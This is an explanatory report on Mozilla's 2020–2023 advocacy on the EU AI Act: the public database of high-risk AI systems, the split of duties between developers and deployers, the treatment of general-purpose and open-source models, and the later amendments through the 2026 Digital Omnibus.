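# Mozilla's 2021 feedback on the European Commission's AI Act proposal

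## The proposal, the consultation and what Mozilla said

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted an amended version in 2024. In between, companies, campaign groups, researchers and governments argued over what the law should require and of whom. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, advised the Commission before a draft existed, commented on the draft the day it came out, and was still writing to the negotiators in the summer of 2023. Its main requests concerned a public database of high-risk AI systems, the division of legal duties between organisations that build these systems and those that use them, and people's right to complain when a system harms them.

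### What the Commission proposed

The draft had its roots in product safety law. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU rules on goods. The main enforcers were to be market surveillance authorities, which are common in EU product law. The Commission was in effect treating an AI system much as it treats a toy or a lift, which the maker may sell anywhere in the single market after showing that it meets the requirements. The two scholars note that the draft combined this approach to trade with broad concerns about fundamental rights, in a structure unfamiliar to many information lawyers.

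The proposed law's requirements depended on a system's risk. It banned four practices: two forms of manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, and police use of live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. The police ban had exceptions. Most of the requirements applied to the next level, high-risk systems. For a third level, which included chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty was to tell people what they were dealing with. For everything else, the Commission and the member states would only encourage voluntary codes of conduct. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points out that the law did not cover systems designed exclusively for military purposes.

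Nearly all of Mozilla's requests concerned the high-risk level, which had two parts. The first covered AI used as a safety component of products that already needed an outside inspection before sale. The second covered sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the draft, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. The Commission could add uses to that list later, but only within eight fixed areas.

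A high-risk system had to meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also had to allow for human oversight, for instance through an interface that let the person in charge understand the system's limits and monitor its operation. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the maximum fine as €30 million or 6% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

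These duties fell on the provider and the deployer. The *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a software firm sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applications, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The applicant, who has the most to lose, is neither. The 2021 draft called the deployer the "user", which is easy to misread as the applicant. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius remind readers that the "users" of a social scoring system are the authorities, not the citizens. Mozilla mostly wrote "developer" where the law has "provider".

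The proposal placed most of the duties on the provider, as Maximilian Gahntz, a senior policy researcher at Mozilla, explained in *How to make sure the EU AI Act delivers on its promise* (2022). A high-risk system would have to be assessed against the requirements before use, in most cases by its developer, and national watchdogs would handle enforcement. European standards bodies would write technical standards, and a system that followed them would count as compliant with no further assessment. The provider would then put the CE mark, also found on electrical goods, on its product and enter the system in a public EU database.

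Self-assessment has practical advantages, because the provider knows the system best and small firms may not be able to afford outside audits. Even so, some critics thought self-assessment would cost too much. The Commission put a conformity assessment at around €7,000, but Annika Linck of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Tech Monitor that this covered only the audit and left out the staff who prepare for it and any consultants they need. The drawback of self-assessment is that the company that wants to sell the system also judges whether it may. This makes a public database more important than it would be under independent inspection, because if no outsider examines a hiring program before it goes on sale, outsiders need another way to learn that it exists.

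### The feedback round of 2021

The Commission's feedback period closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 contributions, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Tech Monitor described the response as far larger than other technology bills had drawn. Much of the industry wanted the law to cover less. TechUK, a British trade body, complained that the definition of AI included ordinary statistical software, and Huawei and IBM also asked for a narrower definition. TechUK also wanted to limit the high-risk label to systems with a high probability of harming a user.

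Digital rights groups, by contrast, wanted stricter rules. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, called for stronger transparency requirements and enforcement in its submission, *Draft AI Act*. Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) has one chapter on the relative lack of obligations for "users" of AI and another on widening the database. Both points were therefore in circulation by August 2021, whoever raised them first, and Mozilla pressed them in 2022.

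A contribution of this kind has little formal weight. Only the Commission can propose an EU law, and it had already settled its text when it invited feedback. It passes a summary of the comments to the Parliament and the Council, and neither has to reply to them. Each works out its own version of the law, and negotiators from all three institutions then settle the differences in closed talks known as the trilogue. A comment changes the law only if a member of Parliament or a government turns it into an amendment.

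The comments put positions on record early, and Tech Monitor read the companies' submissions as a preview of what they would lobby for over the following months. That lobbying happens largely in meetings. On the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms from the same period, two campaign groups counted 271 meetings held by Commission officials, 75% of them with industry lobbyists. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, also collected written views on the AI Act through his office until 14 February 2022, for the Legal Affairs committee's opinion on the draft, as Jordan de la Prida and a co-author reported. A submission to the Commission in the summer of 2021 was therefore one of several opportunities to comment, and it came too late to influence the draft itself.

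### Mozilla's record, 2020 to 2023

Mozilla first commented early enough to influence the draft. In February 2020 the Commission had published a white paper, a document that sets out options before a law exists, and asked the public for comments. Raegan MacDonald, later Mozilla's director of global public policy, summarised Mozilla's answer in a post on 22 June 2020, *Mozilla's response to EU Commission Public Consultation on AI* (Mozilla, 2020). Mozilla advised the Commission to build the law on four pillars.

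- Accountability meant protection against the harms of particular AI applications, through new tools such as a risk-based approach and through better enforcement of existing law, for example on consumer protection.
- Scrutiny meant that individuals, researchers and governments could understand and evaluate AI systems and the decisions that rest on them. Mozilla's examples were inspection of algorithms, audits, and *user-facing transparency*, which is telling a person that they are dealing with an AI system or with AI-made content.
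- Documentation meant a better public picture of where AI is in use, "especially in the public sector". Here Mozilla suggested human rights impact assessments at the design stage and government registries that map public-sector AI.
- Contestability meant that people and groups whom an AI application harms could challenge it and seek redress, for instance by collective action.

The post covered accountability in the most detail because the Commission's questions did. Mozilla wanted the Commission to clarify who would assess risk, when and how. It argued that context and use are critical to any such assessment, and that risk mitigation should not be the only option, since a moratorium might sometimes be better.

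Eight Mozilla fellows (independent researchers and activists whom the organisation funds) contributed to that response. Several also took part in separate filings, and some criticised the Commission more strongly than Mozilla did. The white paper had proposed that an application should generally count as high-risk only when both the sector and the intended use involved significant risks. Frederike Kaltheuner objected, in remarks collected by the Mozilla Foundation, that for certain groups of people any application of AI carries a risk of discrimination. Fieke Jansen proposed four grades of harm, with an outright ban for the highest. Another criticism in the collection was that the Commission considered risk only when a product entered the market, although risk can arise well before or long after that. Mozilla's own response accepted a risk-based law and asked for improvements to it.

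The draft of April 2021, with its graded risk levels, bans and public register of high-risk systems, came closer to this advice than the white paper had. MacDonald responded the day it was published, in Mozilla (2021), *Mozilla reacts to publication of EU's draft regulation on AI*. She was glad that the draft reflected "several of our recommendations", a phrase that links to the June 2020 response. She welcomed the register and the disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and tied both to *systemic transparency*, Mozilla's term for information that lets regulators, researchers and journalists examine how AI is used across society. Her one reservation about the register was that its value would depend on what information it held.

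MacDonald also said that some of the safeguards and "red lines" needed a lot of improvement, without naming them. That summer, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius gave reasons to think the bans were weak. The ban on manipulation applied only where a system caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to a person, so it didn't cover harm that builds up slowly or falls on a group. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for a forbidden use. They expected vendors of social scoring systems to blame their users, and users to reply that the score had never decided anything by itself, leaving nobody clearly liable. Mozilla later responded to the same kind of gap by arguing that duties should be shared along the supply chain.

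No copy of Mozilla's submission to the 2021 feedback round has surfaced, so this account of its requests relies on MacDonald's summary of June 2020, her statement of April 2021, Gahntz's recommendations of spring 2022 and Mozilla's statements of 2023. This makes the requests harder to date, because most of the detailed wording comes from Gahntz, who wrote almost exactly a year after the Commission's proposal and just after Parliament's lead negotiators had published their own draft. In comments on another subject, sent to the US standards agency NIST around the start of May 2022, Mozilla referred to "our position" on the AI Act and linked to Gahntz's text.

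Gahntz made three main recommendations. Lawmakers should divide responsibility for high-risk systems effectively along the supply chain, make the public database a foundation for oversight, and give people and communities the means to act when AI harms them. Redress was already a pillar of Mozilla's position in 2020. Mozilla had also asked for a register in 2020, but of the AI that public bodies use, whereas the Commission proposed that providers register the high-risk systems they sell. Gahntz asked that deployers register too, which revived the earlier interest in use and extended it to private companies. The first recommendation, which involves duties for deployers, is the newest. The 2020 summary only hints at such duties in a remark about context and use, and the April 2021 statement does not mention them. Mozilla may well have raised them in the summer of 2021, as Access Now did, but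 the first dated Mozilla text containing the request is from 2022.

Later documents mostly dealt with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can be used for many different tasks. Mozilla published a policy brief on it in November 2022, which Open Future's *Mozilla position paper on AI Act and GPAI* (2022) summarises as a plea for rules that would not discourage open-source releases. When Parliament voted on its version in June 2023, the Mozilla Foundation welcomed several changes it had pushed for, including more accountability along the supply chain. In August, Gahntz sent Parliament's negotiators *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue*, which warned among other things that a requirement to involve independent experts could become a formality unless the law defined independence.

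### From draft to law

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees shared the lead on the AI Act. Their respective rapporteurs, who drafted Parliament's amendments and negotiated on its behalf, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Gahntz was responding to their April 2022 report.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to take effect in stages. Those for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them, so the high-risk duties that Mozilla spent three years trying to shape do not yet apply.

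| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 August 2021 | The feedback period closes |
| April 2022 | Parliament's rapporteurs publish their draft report |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its negotiating position, the "general approach" |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement in the trilogue |
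| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the AI Act, after votes in both that spring |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin to apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin to apply to AI in regulated products |

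## The public database of high-risk AI systems

Most people will encounter the AI Act's transparency rules as an on-screen notice that identifies a chatbot or a deepfake. Article 52 of the 2021 proposal required these notices, and Article 50 of the Act now does. Mozilla supported this user-facing transparency, but in ZDNet's *The EU AI Act could help get to Trustworthy AI*, Gahntz also argued for systemic transparency, so that outsiders could examine how AI systems affect people and communities.

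Amber Sinha, a senior fellow at Mozilla, called Article 52 a particularly narrow form of transparency, because it reveals only that an AI system exists. Access Now pointed out that a label on a pornographic deepfake does not undo the damage to the woman it depicts. A notice also reaches one person at a time. A job applicant who learns that a program ranked her application can't tell whether it marks women down, because she can't see how it ranked the other applications.

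In 2023 the European Parliament tried to expand the notices to cover, where relevant, which functions used AI, whether a human supervised them, who was responsible for the decision and how to object. That would have helped the applicant contest her own result. But a researcher looking for a pattern across thousands of applicants first has to know which employers use the program, and Mozilla wanted the public database to provide that kind of information.

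### The register in the 2021 proposal

Article 51 of the Commission's proposal required the provider of a system for any use listed in Annex III to register it before selling it or putting it into service. Under Article 60, the Commission would run the database and open it to the public. The twelve points in Annex VIII specified what an entry would cover, including contact details for the provider and its representatives, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, its status (on the market, withdrawn or recalled), any certificate from an outside inspector, the member states where it was available, the provider's declaration that it met the requirements, the instructions for use and an optional web link.

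Deployers had no role in the database. Gahntz argued that high-level information from developers would not show how, or for what exact purpose, a system was used "on the ground", which was arguably where transparency mattered most. Access Now had made the same case in its August 2021 submission, using the example of school admissions. Learning that software for assigning pupils to schools is on sale somewhere in the EU is of little use to a family that needs to know whether its own school authority uses it.

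Cities had already begun to make their own use of AI more transparent. In 2020 Mozilla joined a group of cities, think tanks and research institutes in submitting a paper on public procurement to the white paper consultation. The Mozilla Foundation reported that the group urged the EU to follow Amsterdam and Helsinki, which were exploring how to use purchase contracts to make AI vendors more open. The signatories worried that public agencies often lacked the knowledge to audit what they bought, and they wanted binding contract clauses instead of guidelines. Touria Meliani, then deputy mayor of Amsterdam, said that anyone should be able to check how an algorithm decides, not just people with a technical background. Both cities opened public registers of their own algorithms later that year. The registers let outsiders compare many systems, which a contract clause for a single buyer does not,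 but they covered only the public sector.

### Mozilla's requests of 2022

Gahntz asked for three changes to the database in spring 2022.

- Every deployer of a high-risk system, public or private, should register it and give meaningful information about its exact purpose and the context of its use.
- Developers should add descriptions of the system's design, general logic and performance, along with foreseeable unintended consequences and sources of risk. He made an exception for details that would raise the risk of abuse by others.
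- The database should include serious incidents and malfunctions, which developers would in any case have to report to national regulators.

Access Now wanted the database to contain every impact assessment, meaning a deployer's written study of how a system could affect people's rights. Public authorities would publish theirs in full. Private companies could redact theirs where necessary, but would have to give the full version to anyone who asked. Mozilla asked for information about use, but not for the assessments.

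### Who has to register

Gahntz noted that the rapporteurs Benifei and Tudorache's *Draft Report*, dated 20 April 2022, already obliged public authorities to register the high-risk systems they deploy.

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 went only a little further. It kept the registration duty for public bodies and those acting for them, and added companies designated as *gatekeepers* under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. All other deployers could register voluntarily. In its statement on the day of the vote, the Mozilla Foundation welcomed the duty for the public sector and the voluntary option but did not mention gatekeepers. The omission is a little surprising, since this was the only part of Parliament's text that would have required private deployers to register. It would have applied to very few of them, as the Commission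 named only six companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, when it designated the first gatekeepers that September. Parliament's drafting was also inconsistent, because Article 60 required gatekeepers to fill in the deployer's form but the form's heading left them out.

The gatekeeper clause was dropped in the trilogue. The European Commission's *Article 49*, a web page with the law as amended in July 2026, limits deployers' duty to register to public authorities, EU institutions and bodies, and persons acting on their behalf. The option for other deployers to register voluntarily remains only in recital 131, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71 EU Database for High-Risk AI Systems Listed in Annex III* reprints beside the article. A recital explains a law's purpose but is not itself binding. Article 71, which governs the database, provides only for entries by deployers that are public bodies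 or act for them, so a supermarket chain that wanted to register its hiring software would have little legal basis for doing so.

### What an entry contains

The table compares the information in the three versions of Annex VIII. The rows about deployers apply only to those that register.

| Information in the entry | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
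| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Components and functions that the AI supports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operating logic | No | Basic explanation | Basic and concise description |
| Data the system uses | No | Categories and nature of the data | Data and inputs, described briefly |
| Instructions for use | Yes, except in policing and migration | No | Yes, except in policing and migration |
| Deployer's aims, and where and when it uses the system | No | Yes | No |
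| Deployer's arrangements for human oversight | No | Yes | No |
| Summaries of the deployer's impact assessments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Serious incidents | No | No | No |

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* now requires a "basic and concise" description of the information a system uses and its operating logic. This is Mozilla's clearest gain, since the 2021 list contained nothing like it. However, the wording gives providers a lot of discretion over how much detail to give, and the form has no separate line for design, performance or foreseeable risks.

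Some of that can still reach the public through the instructions for use, which Article 13 of the Act requires to cover a system's capabilities and limits, its accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. The Commission included the instructions in its 2021 list, though Gahntz did not discuss them. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding the explanation of a system's logic to the list but deleting the instructions, the document most likely to describe the system's weaknesses. The final law includes both the explanation and the instructions.

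Parliament's version came much closer than the final law to meeting Mozilla's request for information on context of use. Its form for deployers included the specific outcomes they sought, the area and period of use, and the people or bodies responsible for the resulting decisions. The final form has five items: contact details for the deployer, contact details for the person filling in the form, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment and, where applicable, a summary of the data protection impact assessment. Readers have to work out the context from the summaries, so how much they learn depends largely on how carefully each agency writes them.

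Parliament had also planned a section for foundation models. Their providers would have had to describe capabilities, limitations, test results and foreseeable risks, including any they had failed to reduce and why. Gahntz had wanted a similar description for high-risk systems. The final Annex VIII has no section for foundation models.

None of the three versions includes incidents. Parliament tightened incident reporting by cutting the provider's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and requiring deployers to report serious incidents they had identified. National authorities would have sent the reports once a year to a new AI Office, which would have included a review of them in its annual report. The public would have had an overview, but no way to look up a particular product's incidents. Under the final law, the only sign of trouble in a database entry is the system's status, which can be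 "recalled". An entry would therefore not show that a system had caused a serious incident if it stayed on the market.

### Police, borders and infrastructure

The final law is less open than the Commission's 2021 draft in one respect. The draft made everything in the database public and left out only the instructions for use for policing and migration systems. Parliament also kept the entries for these systems public. Under the final Article 49, providers and deployers of high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control register in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can access. Recital 131 restricts each supervisor to its own country's part.

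These entries are also shorter. Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and border policy in Europe, has a copy of the 2024 form, *Annex II*, that marks the fields that do not apply to them. The provider gives its contact details and the system's name, purpose, status and countries of use, but not its operating logic. The police or border authority gives its contact details and a link to the provider's entry, but no summary of any impact assessment. So even an official with access would learn less about a police system from the database than the public can learn about a welfare system.

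High-risk AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic control and the supply of water and electricity, are not registered in the EU database. Article 49 requires these systems to be registered at national level, in a provision that does not mention public access. Public bodies that use them are also exempt from the deployer's duty to register, so a city-owned waterworks does not have to register its use of such a system in the EU database.

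### A welfare agency, a bank and a police force

Suppose a welfare agency, a private bank and a police force each buy a program from an outside firm. The agency uses its program to decide who is eligible for a benefit, the bank uses its program to score loan applicants, and the police use theirs to judge how reliable a piece of evidence is. Annex III lists all three uses.

A claimant could look up the welfare agency in the database and find that it uses the program. She could then follow the link to the vendor's entry and read what the program is for, which data it takes in, roughly how it works and the limits listed in its instructions. She could also read the agency's summaries of its impact assessments. She would not find out whether the program had gone wrong elsewhere, but she, a journalist or an advice centre would know what to ask about.

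The vendor of the credit-scoring program has to publish the same kind of entry, but the bank doesn't have to appear in the database. A loan applicant could learn that the program is on the market in her country, but not whether her bank uses it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, explains that deployers who evaluate creditworthiness must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start. Unlike an agency, the bank doesn't have to put a summary of its assessment in the database. If the bank had built the program itself, it would count as the provider and would have to register.

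The public would find no entry for the police program from either the vendor or the police force. A defence lawyer who suspected that software had assessed the evidence against a client would have to find out by other means.

### The 2026 change to registration

A provider may judge that its system is not high-risk even though it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the 2024 law, the provider still had to register the system and summarise its reasons. Since providers make this judgment themselves, the database entry is the main way for outsiders to notice a doubtful judgment.

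In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty to reduce the burden of registration. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that both Parliament and the Council restored the duty, and that the agreement of May 2026 kept it with simplified content. The amended form no longer includes the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of member states where the system is available, but it still includes the legal condition the provider relies on. A researcher could see which exemption a vendor of hiring software had claimed, but would have to ask the vendor or a regulator for the reasons. The provider must still write those reasons down before the system goes on sale, so the change saves it, at most, the work of writing a short summary.

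Article 71 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up the database, and requires the public part to be easy to navigate and machine-readable so that researchers can analyse many entries at once. It is unclear whether the database is running yet. Even if it is, it will have few if any compulsory entries for now, because the high-risk duties for Annex III uses start only in December 2027.

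### Burden, trade secrets and security

Gahntz answered the complaint about paperwork by saying that developers would already have all the information he wanted them to publish. The proposal supports this, since his list closely follows Annex IV, which sets out the technical documentation that a provider must keep for the authorities. That documentation already included the system's general logic, its main design choices, its accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk. The extra work would have been to turn a technical file into something the public could read.

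This answer doesn't cover deployers, who hold no such file and are far more numerous. A shop with ten employees that buys a hiring program would have had to register under Mozilla's proposal. The form could be short, like the one for public bodies, and a bank that must write an impact assessment anyway could summarise it with little extra work. Parliament's gatekeeper clause also showed that lawmakers could bind large companies and spare small ones. A lower size threshold would have brought in banks and big employers, where a single system may affect many people. The usual reason for treating the public sector differently is that, as Access Now put it, people can't take their business elsewhere. That distinction is weaker for credit if several banks use the same scoring program, and a database without private deployers can't show whether they do.

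The lawmakers' 2026 case for simplification gives little support to shorter database entries. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. Those delays are a good reason to allow more time, but they did not make a summary of a provider's reasons any harder to write.

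Gahntz did not discuss trade secrets in his 2022 recommendations, and his exception covered only information that others could abuse. Parliament did address trade secrets elsewhere in the law, where it wanted regulators to keep a company's model confidential and delete it after an investigation. The risk of revealing trade secrets in the database depends on the level of detail. A competitor could copy little from a basic description of a system's logic, and the vendor already gives the instructions for use to its customers. The fuller account of the design that Mozilla wanted might well reveal something valuable, so the final law's modest wording seems a fair compromise on this point.

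The secrecy around policing is harder to justify. Suspects could evade a tool if they knew how it worked, and Gahntz's exception would have addressed this concern by withholding those details. The Commission's draft likewise left out the instructions for use. The final law conceals the whole entry, including whether a force uses a given product, even though in many cases knowing this would not help anyone evade it.

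Under the 2021 proposal, a provider had to report an incident as soon as a link between its system and the harm was reasonably likely, so some reports would turn out to be wrong. Publishing reports immediately could damage a blameless company and might make others slower to report. But Gahntz argued that knowing where harm occurs helps to prevent it and to direct enforcement. Regulators could have addressed both concerns by publishing each report only after investigating it. As the law stands, a welfare agency choosing between two programs can't use the database to check whether either has caused a serious incident elsewhere.

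## Dividing responsibility between developers and deployers

A database entry can tell parents that a school uses software to grade essays, but somebody still has to make sure the software grades fairly. The 2021 proposal gave most of that work to the provider. In spring 2022, Gahntz asked lawmakers to divide it along the AI value chain, which runs from the maker of a model, through the organisations that adapt it, to the deployer.

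### Mozilla's argument

Some risks come from how a developer builds a system. If a language model has learned to prefer one style of writing, a school that grades essays with it can't retrain it, but the developer can. Gahntz added that deployers are often much smaller than developers and know less about the technology. He therefore saw good reasons for placing many of the duties on developers, as the Commission had done.

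Other risks come from how an organisation uses a system, and depend on who deploys it, in what setting, and whom it could affect. A program that gives pupils feedback on practice essays can do little harm, but the same program can do a great deal of harm if its marks decide who gets into university. The school knows from the start how it will use the program, whereas the developer may never find out.

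Gahntz concluded that obligations should go to whoever can act on the risk. Deployers should be responsible for how they use a system, but the law should not give them obligations they "cannot effectively comply with". Developers should not be solely responsible for what their customers do, but they should enable deployers to meet their obligations.

That last condition matters because many risks involve both developers and deployers. Suppose a grading program gives low marks to pupils who learned the school's language late. The school can notice the pattern because it knows the pupils, but only the developer can find the cause in the model and correct it. The developer therefore has to tell the school what to look out for, and the school has to report what it finds.

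### Why "intended purpose" did not fit general-purpose AI

The proposal classified systems by their *intended purpose*, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This works well for a lift, because the manufacturer knows it will carry people between floors, can test it for that, and can tell the buyer the maximum load. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for digital technology companies, observed in its initial findings on the proposal that companies can usually measure safety risks in products. Risks to fundamental rights depend much more on the particular use, and the provider often cannot assess them.

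Gahntz illustrated the problem with GPT-3, a language model from the US company OpenAI that could process almost any text for almost any purpose, with varying success. Using it to summarise a short story was low-risk, but using it to assess student essays was high-risk under the proposal. OpenAI offered the same model for both uses and did not necessarily know which one a customer intended.

OpenAI did not market GPT-3 for any of the uses in Annex III, so the model would probably not have counted as high-risk when OpenAI sold access to it. Even a developer that tried to meet the high-risk requirements voluntarily would have struggled. The draft called for relevant and representative training data, but DIGITALEUROPE objected that whether data is representative depends on the use, so the user is often better placed to judge. For example, a good sample of published fiction is poor evidence of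 how 14-year-olds write.

The draft had only a narrow rule for moving duties down the value chain. Article 28, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reprints beside Parliament's amendments, treated another company as the provider of a high-risk system if it sold the system under its own name or changed the system's intended purpose. A firm that sold an essay grader built on GPT-3 would have become the provider, but Article 28 did not oblige OpenAI to help it. The rule on changed purposes covered only systems that were already high-risk, so it did not clearly cover a school that turned an ordinary text tool into a grader.

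### Contracts, or no duties for the original developer

Industry relied on much the same facts as Mozilla. DIGITALEUROPE argued in August 2021 that a provider can't foresee every use of its system or the data a customer will feed into it, and that in practice only the user can manage many of the obligations. It asked lawmakers to reassess the division of responsibilities and let the parties allocate them by contract.

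Contracts are flexible, and the parties know their own products. However, a school that buys access to a large company's model usually has to accept the standard terms, and the pupil is not a party to the contract. In 2023, Parliament tried to correct part of this imbalance with a clause that would have freed small companies and start-ups from unfair terms imposed by a supplier, but the final law does not include it.

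Some governments went further and wanted to exempt the original developers. Under the Council's first partial draft, from late 2021, putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself have brought it under the AI Act. Whoever adapted it to a high-risk use would have been responsible for compliance. Gahntz called a complete shield for developers "an enormous handout to some of the AI industry's most successful players". One contributor to *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that under the draft companies could avoid conformity assessments for the systems that needed them most. The same contributor saw an advantage in giving general-purpose systems a separate article, because lawmakers could later use it to regulate them without burdening other low-risk AI.

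The employers' federation BusinessEurope took the opposite view. It objected to the Council's later and stricter text, arguing that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of a risk-based law. This is a reasonable objection to applying every high-risk requirement to a model that most customers use for harmless tasks. It is much weaker against a duty to inform customers, since a developer can write one set of documents for all of them.

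### The Council's exclusion rule

By December 2022 the Council had dropped the complete exemption. Its general approach, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to specify how they applied in a secondary law, after a consultation and an impact assessment. It could also set rules for how developers should cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on their technology.

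Article 4c exempted developers from these obligations if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information that came with the system. The text that Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, marked up with its own edits requires the exclusion to be in good faith. An exclusion did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and a developer that learned of misuse had to take steps against it.

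Mozilla wanted the rule removed. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), Gahntz's letter of 10 August, listed "no loophole for original developers" among three points that Parliament's negotiators should not concede. Mozilla argued that a developer should not be able to escape responsibility with a "boilerplate legal disclaimer". Another point was that due diligence should start at the top of the value chain, because the original developer is sometimes the only one who can address a risk. The remaining point was that the law should cover any general-purpose system without one specific intended purpose, not only the language and image models then in the news.

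The word "boilerplate" was a little unfair to the Council, whose rule had real conditions, but those conditions would have been hard to apply. The developer of a popular chatbot can hardly doubt that some teachers will grade essays with it. Depending on how strictly the rule was read, either no such developer could have relied on an exclusion or nearly all of them could.

Developers also have a legitimate reason to exclude certain uses. A ladder manufacturer may warn customers not to use its product as scaffolding, and a developer that does not want its model used in schools needs some way to say so. Mozilla's position is compatible with such exclusions, because a developer could forbid a use and still be required to tell others about the model's weaknesses.

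### Open-source developers

Mozilla, which develops open-source software, asked for lighter duties for some open-source developers. Its summer 2023 post *Openness and AI* argued that openness does not remove responsibility but that obligations should be proportionate. This follows from the idea that duties should go to whoever can carry them out. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with enough computing power can test the model. If the developer also publishes the training data, companies that use or build on the model can examine that too.

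Mozilla proposed reserving special treatment for models whose licences meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which rules out restrictions on how people use the software. It did not want every company that called its model "open" to benefit, because some open models came from community projects but others came from well-resourced companies such as Meta and Stability AI. Mozilla also wanted the law to specify which components a developer has to publish, such as weights and training data. It asked for clarity on when a project becomes commercial, taking revenue into account, with room for individual decisions in difficult cases.

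Mozilla had an interest in the outcome because it was building open-source AI through Mozilla.ai. In a footnote to the August letter, the Mozilla Foundation said it was not seeking to exempt Mozilla from obligations "in the context of our own commercial activities". It wanted to protect small and community-driven projects from more compliance work than they could handle.

### From foundation models to the final law

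Parliament's June 2023 position came closest to what Mozilla wanted from developers. It introduced duties for providers of *foundation models*. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reports that Parliament defined these as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Article 28b required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release, with help from independent experts, and to document the risks they could not remove. They also had to check their data sources, test the model, and write instructions that would enable companies further down the chain to comply. Developers of generative AI had to add safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. The law firm Fieldfisher's commentary, *The proposed regulation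 of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, called the documentation duties extremely extensive.

Article 28b also applied to open-source models, without the lighter duties Mozilla wanted for them. In its August letter, Mozilla also criticised the definition for concentrating on data, when a model's size and the computing power used to train it matter too. It warned that the tests Parliament relied on go out of date quickly and often come from the developers themselves.

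The trilogue had to combine two approaches. The Council's text regulated general-purpose systems, while Parliament's regulated the models inside them, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a November note for member states. The compromise in the note set light duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with "systemic risks", identified partly by the amount of computation used in training.

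Under the same note, providers of general-purpose systems that a deployer could use directly for a high-risk purpose would still have had to list such uses in the instructions and meet an adapted set of requirements. The rule would have covered a chatbot that can grade essays, but the final law has no such rule.

The law does regulate the models themselves. Article 53 requires developers to document their models, inform companies that want to build on them about their capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more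 than 10²⁵ computing operations. OpenAI estimated that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly one thirtieth of that threshold.

The developer of a model like GPT-3 would therefore have to give its customers information, but would not have to reduce foreseeable risks before release, a duty Parliament had wanted. Open-source developers who publish a model's weights and information on its architecture and use are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It is close to the proportionate treatment Mozilla sought, although a developer can qualify without releasing its training data.

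### How duties pass along the chain

Article 25 now covers the case that the 2021 draft left unclear. A deployer or any other company becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but must give the new provider information, technical access and other help.

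Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs. They must also make sure that the input data is relevant and representative, to the extent that they control it. These duties address Mozilla's request to hold deployers accountable for how they use AI systems.

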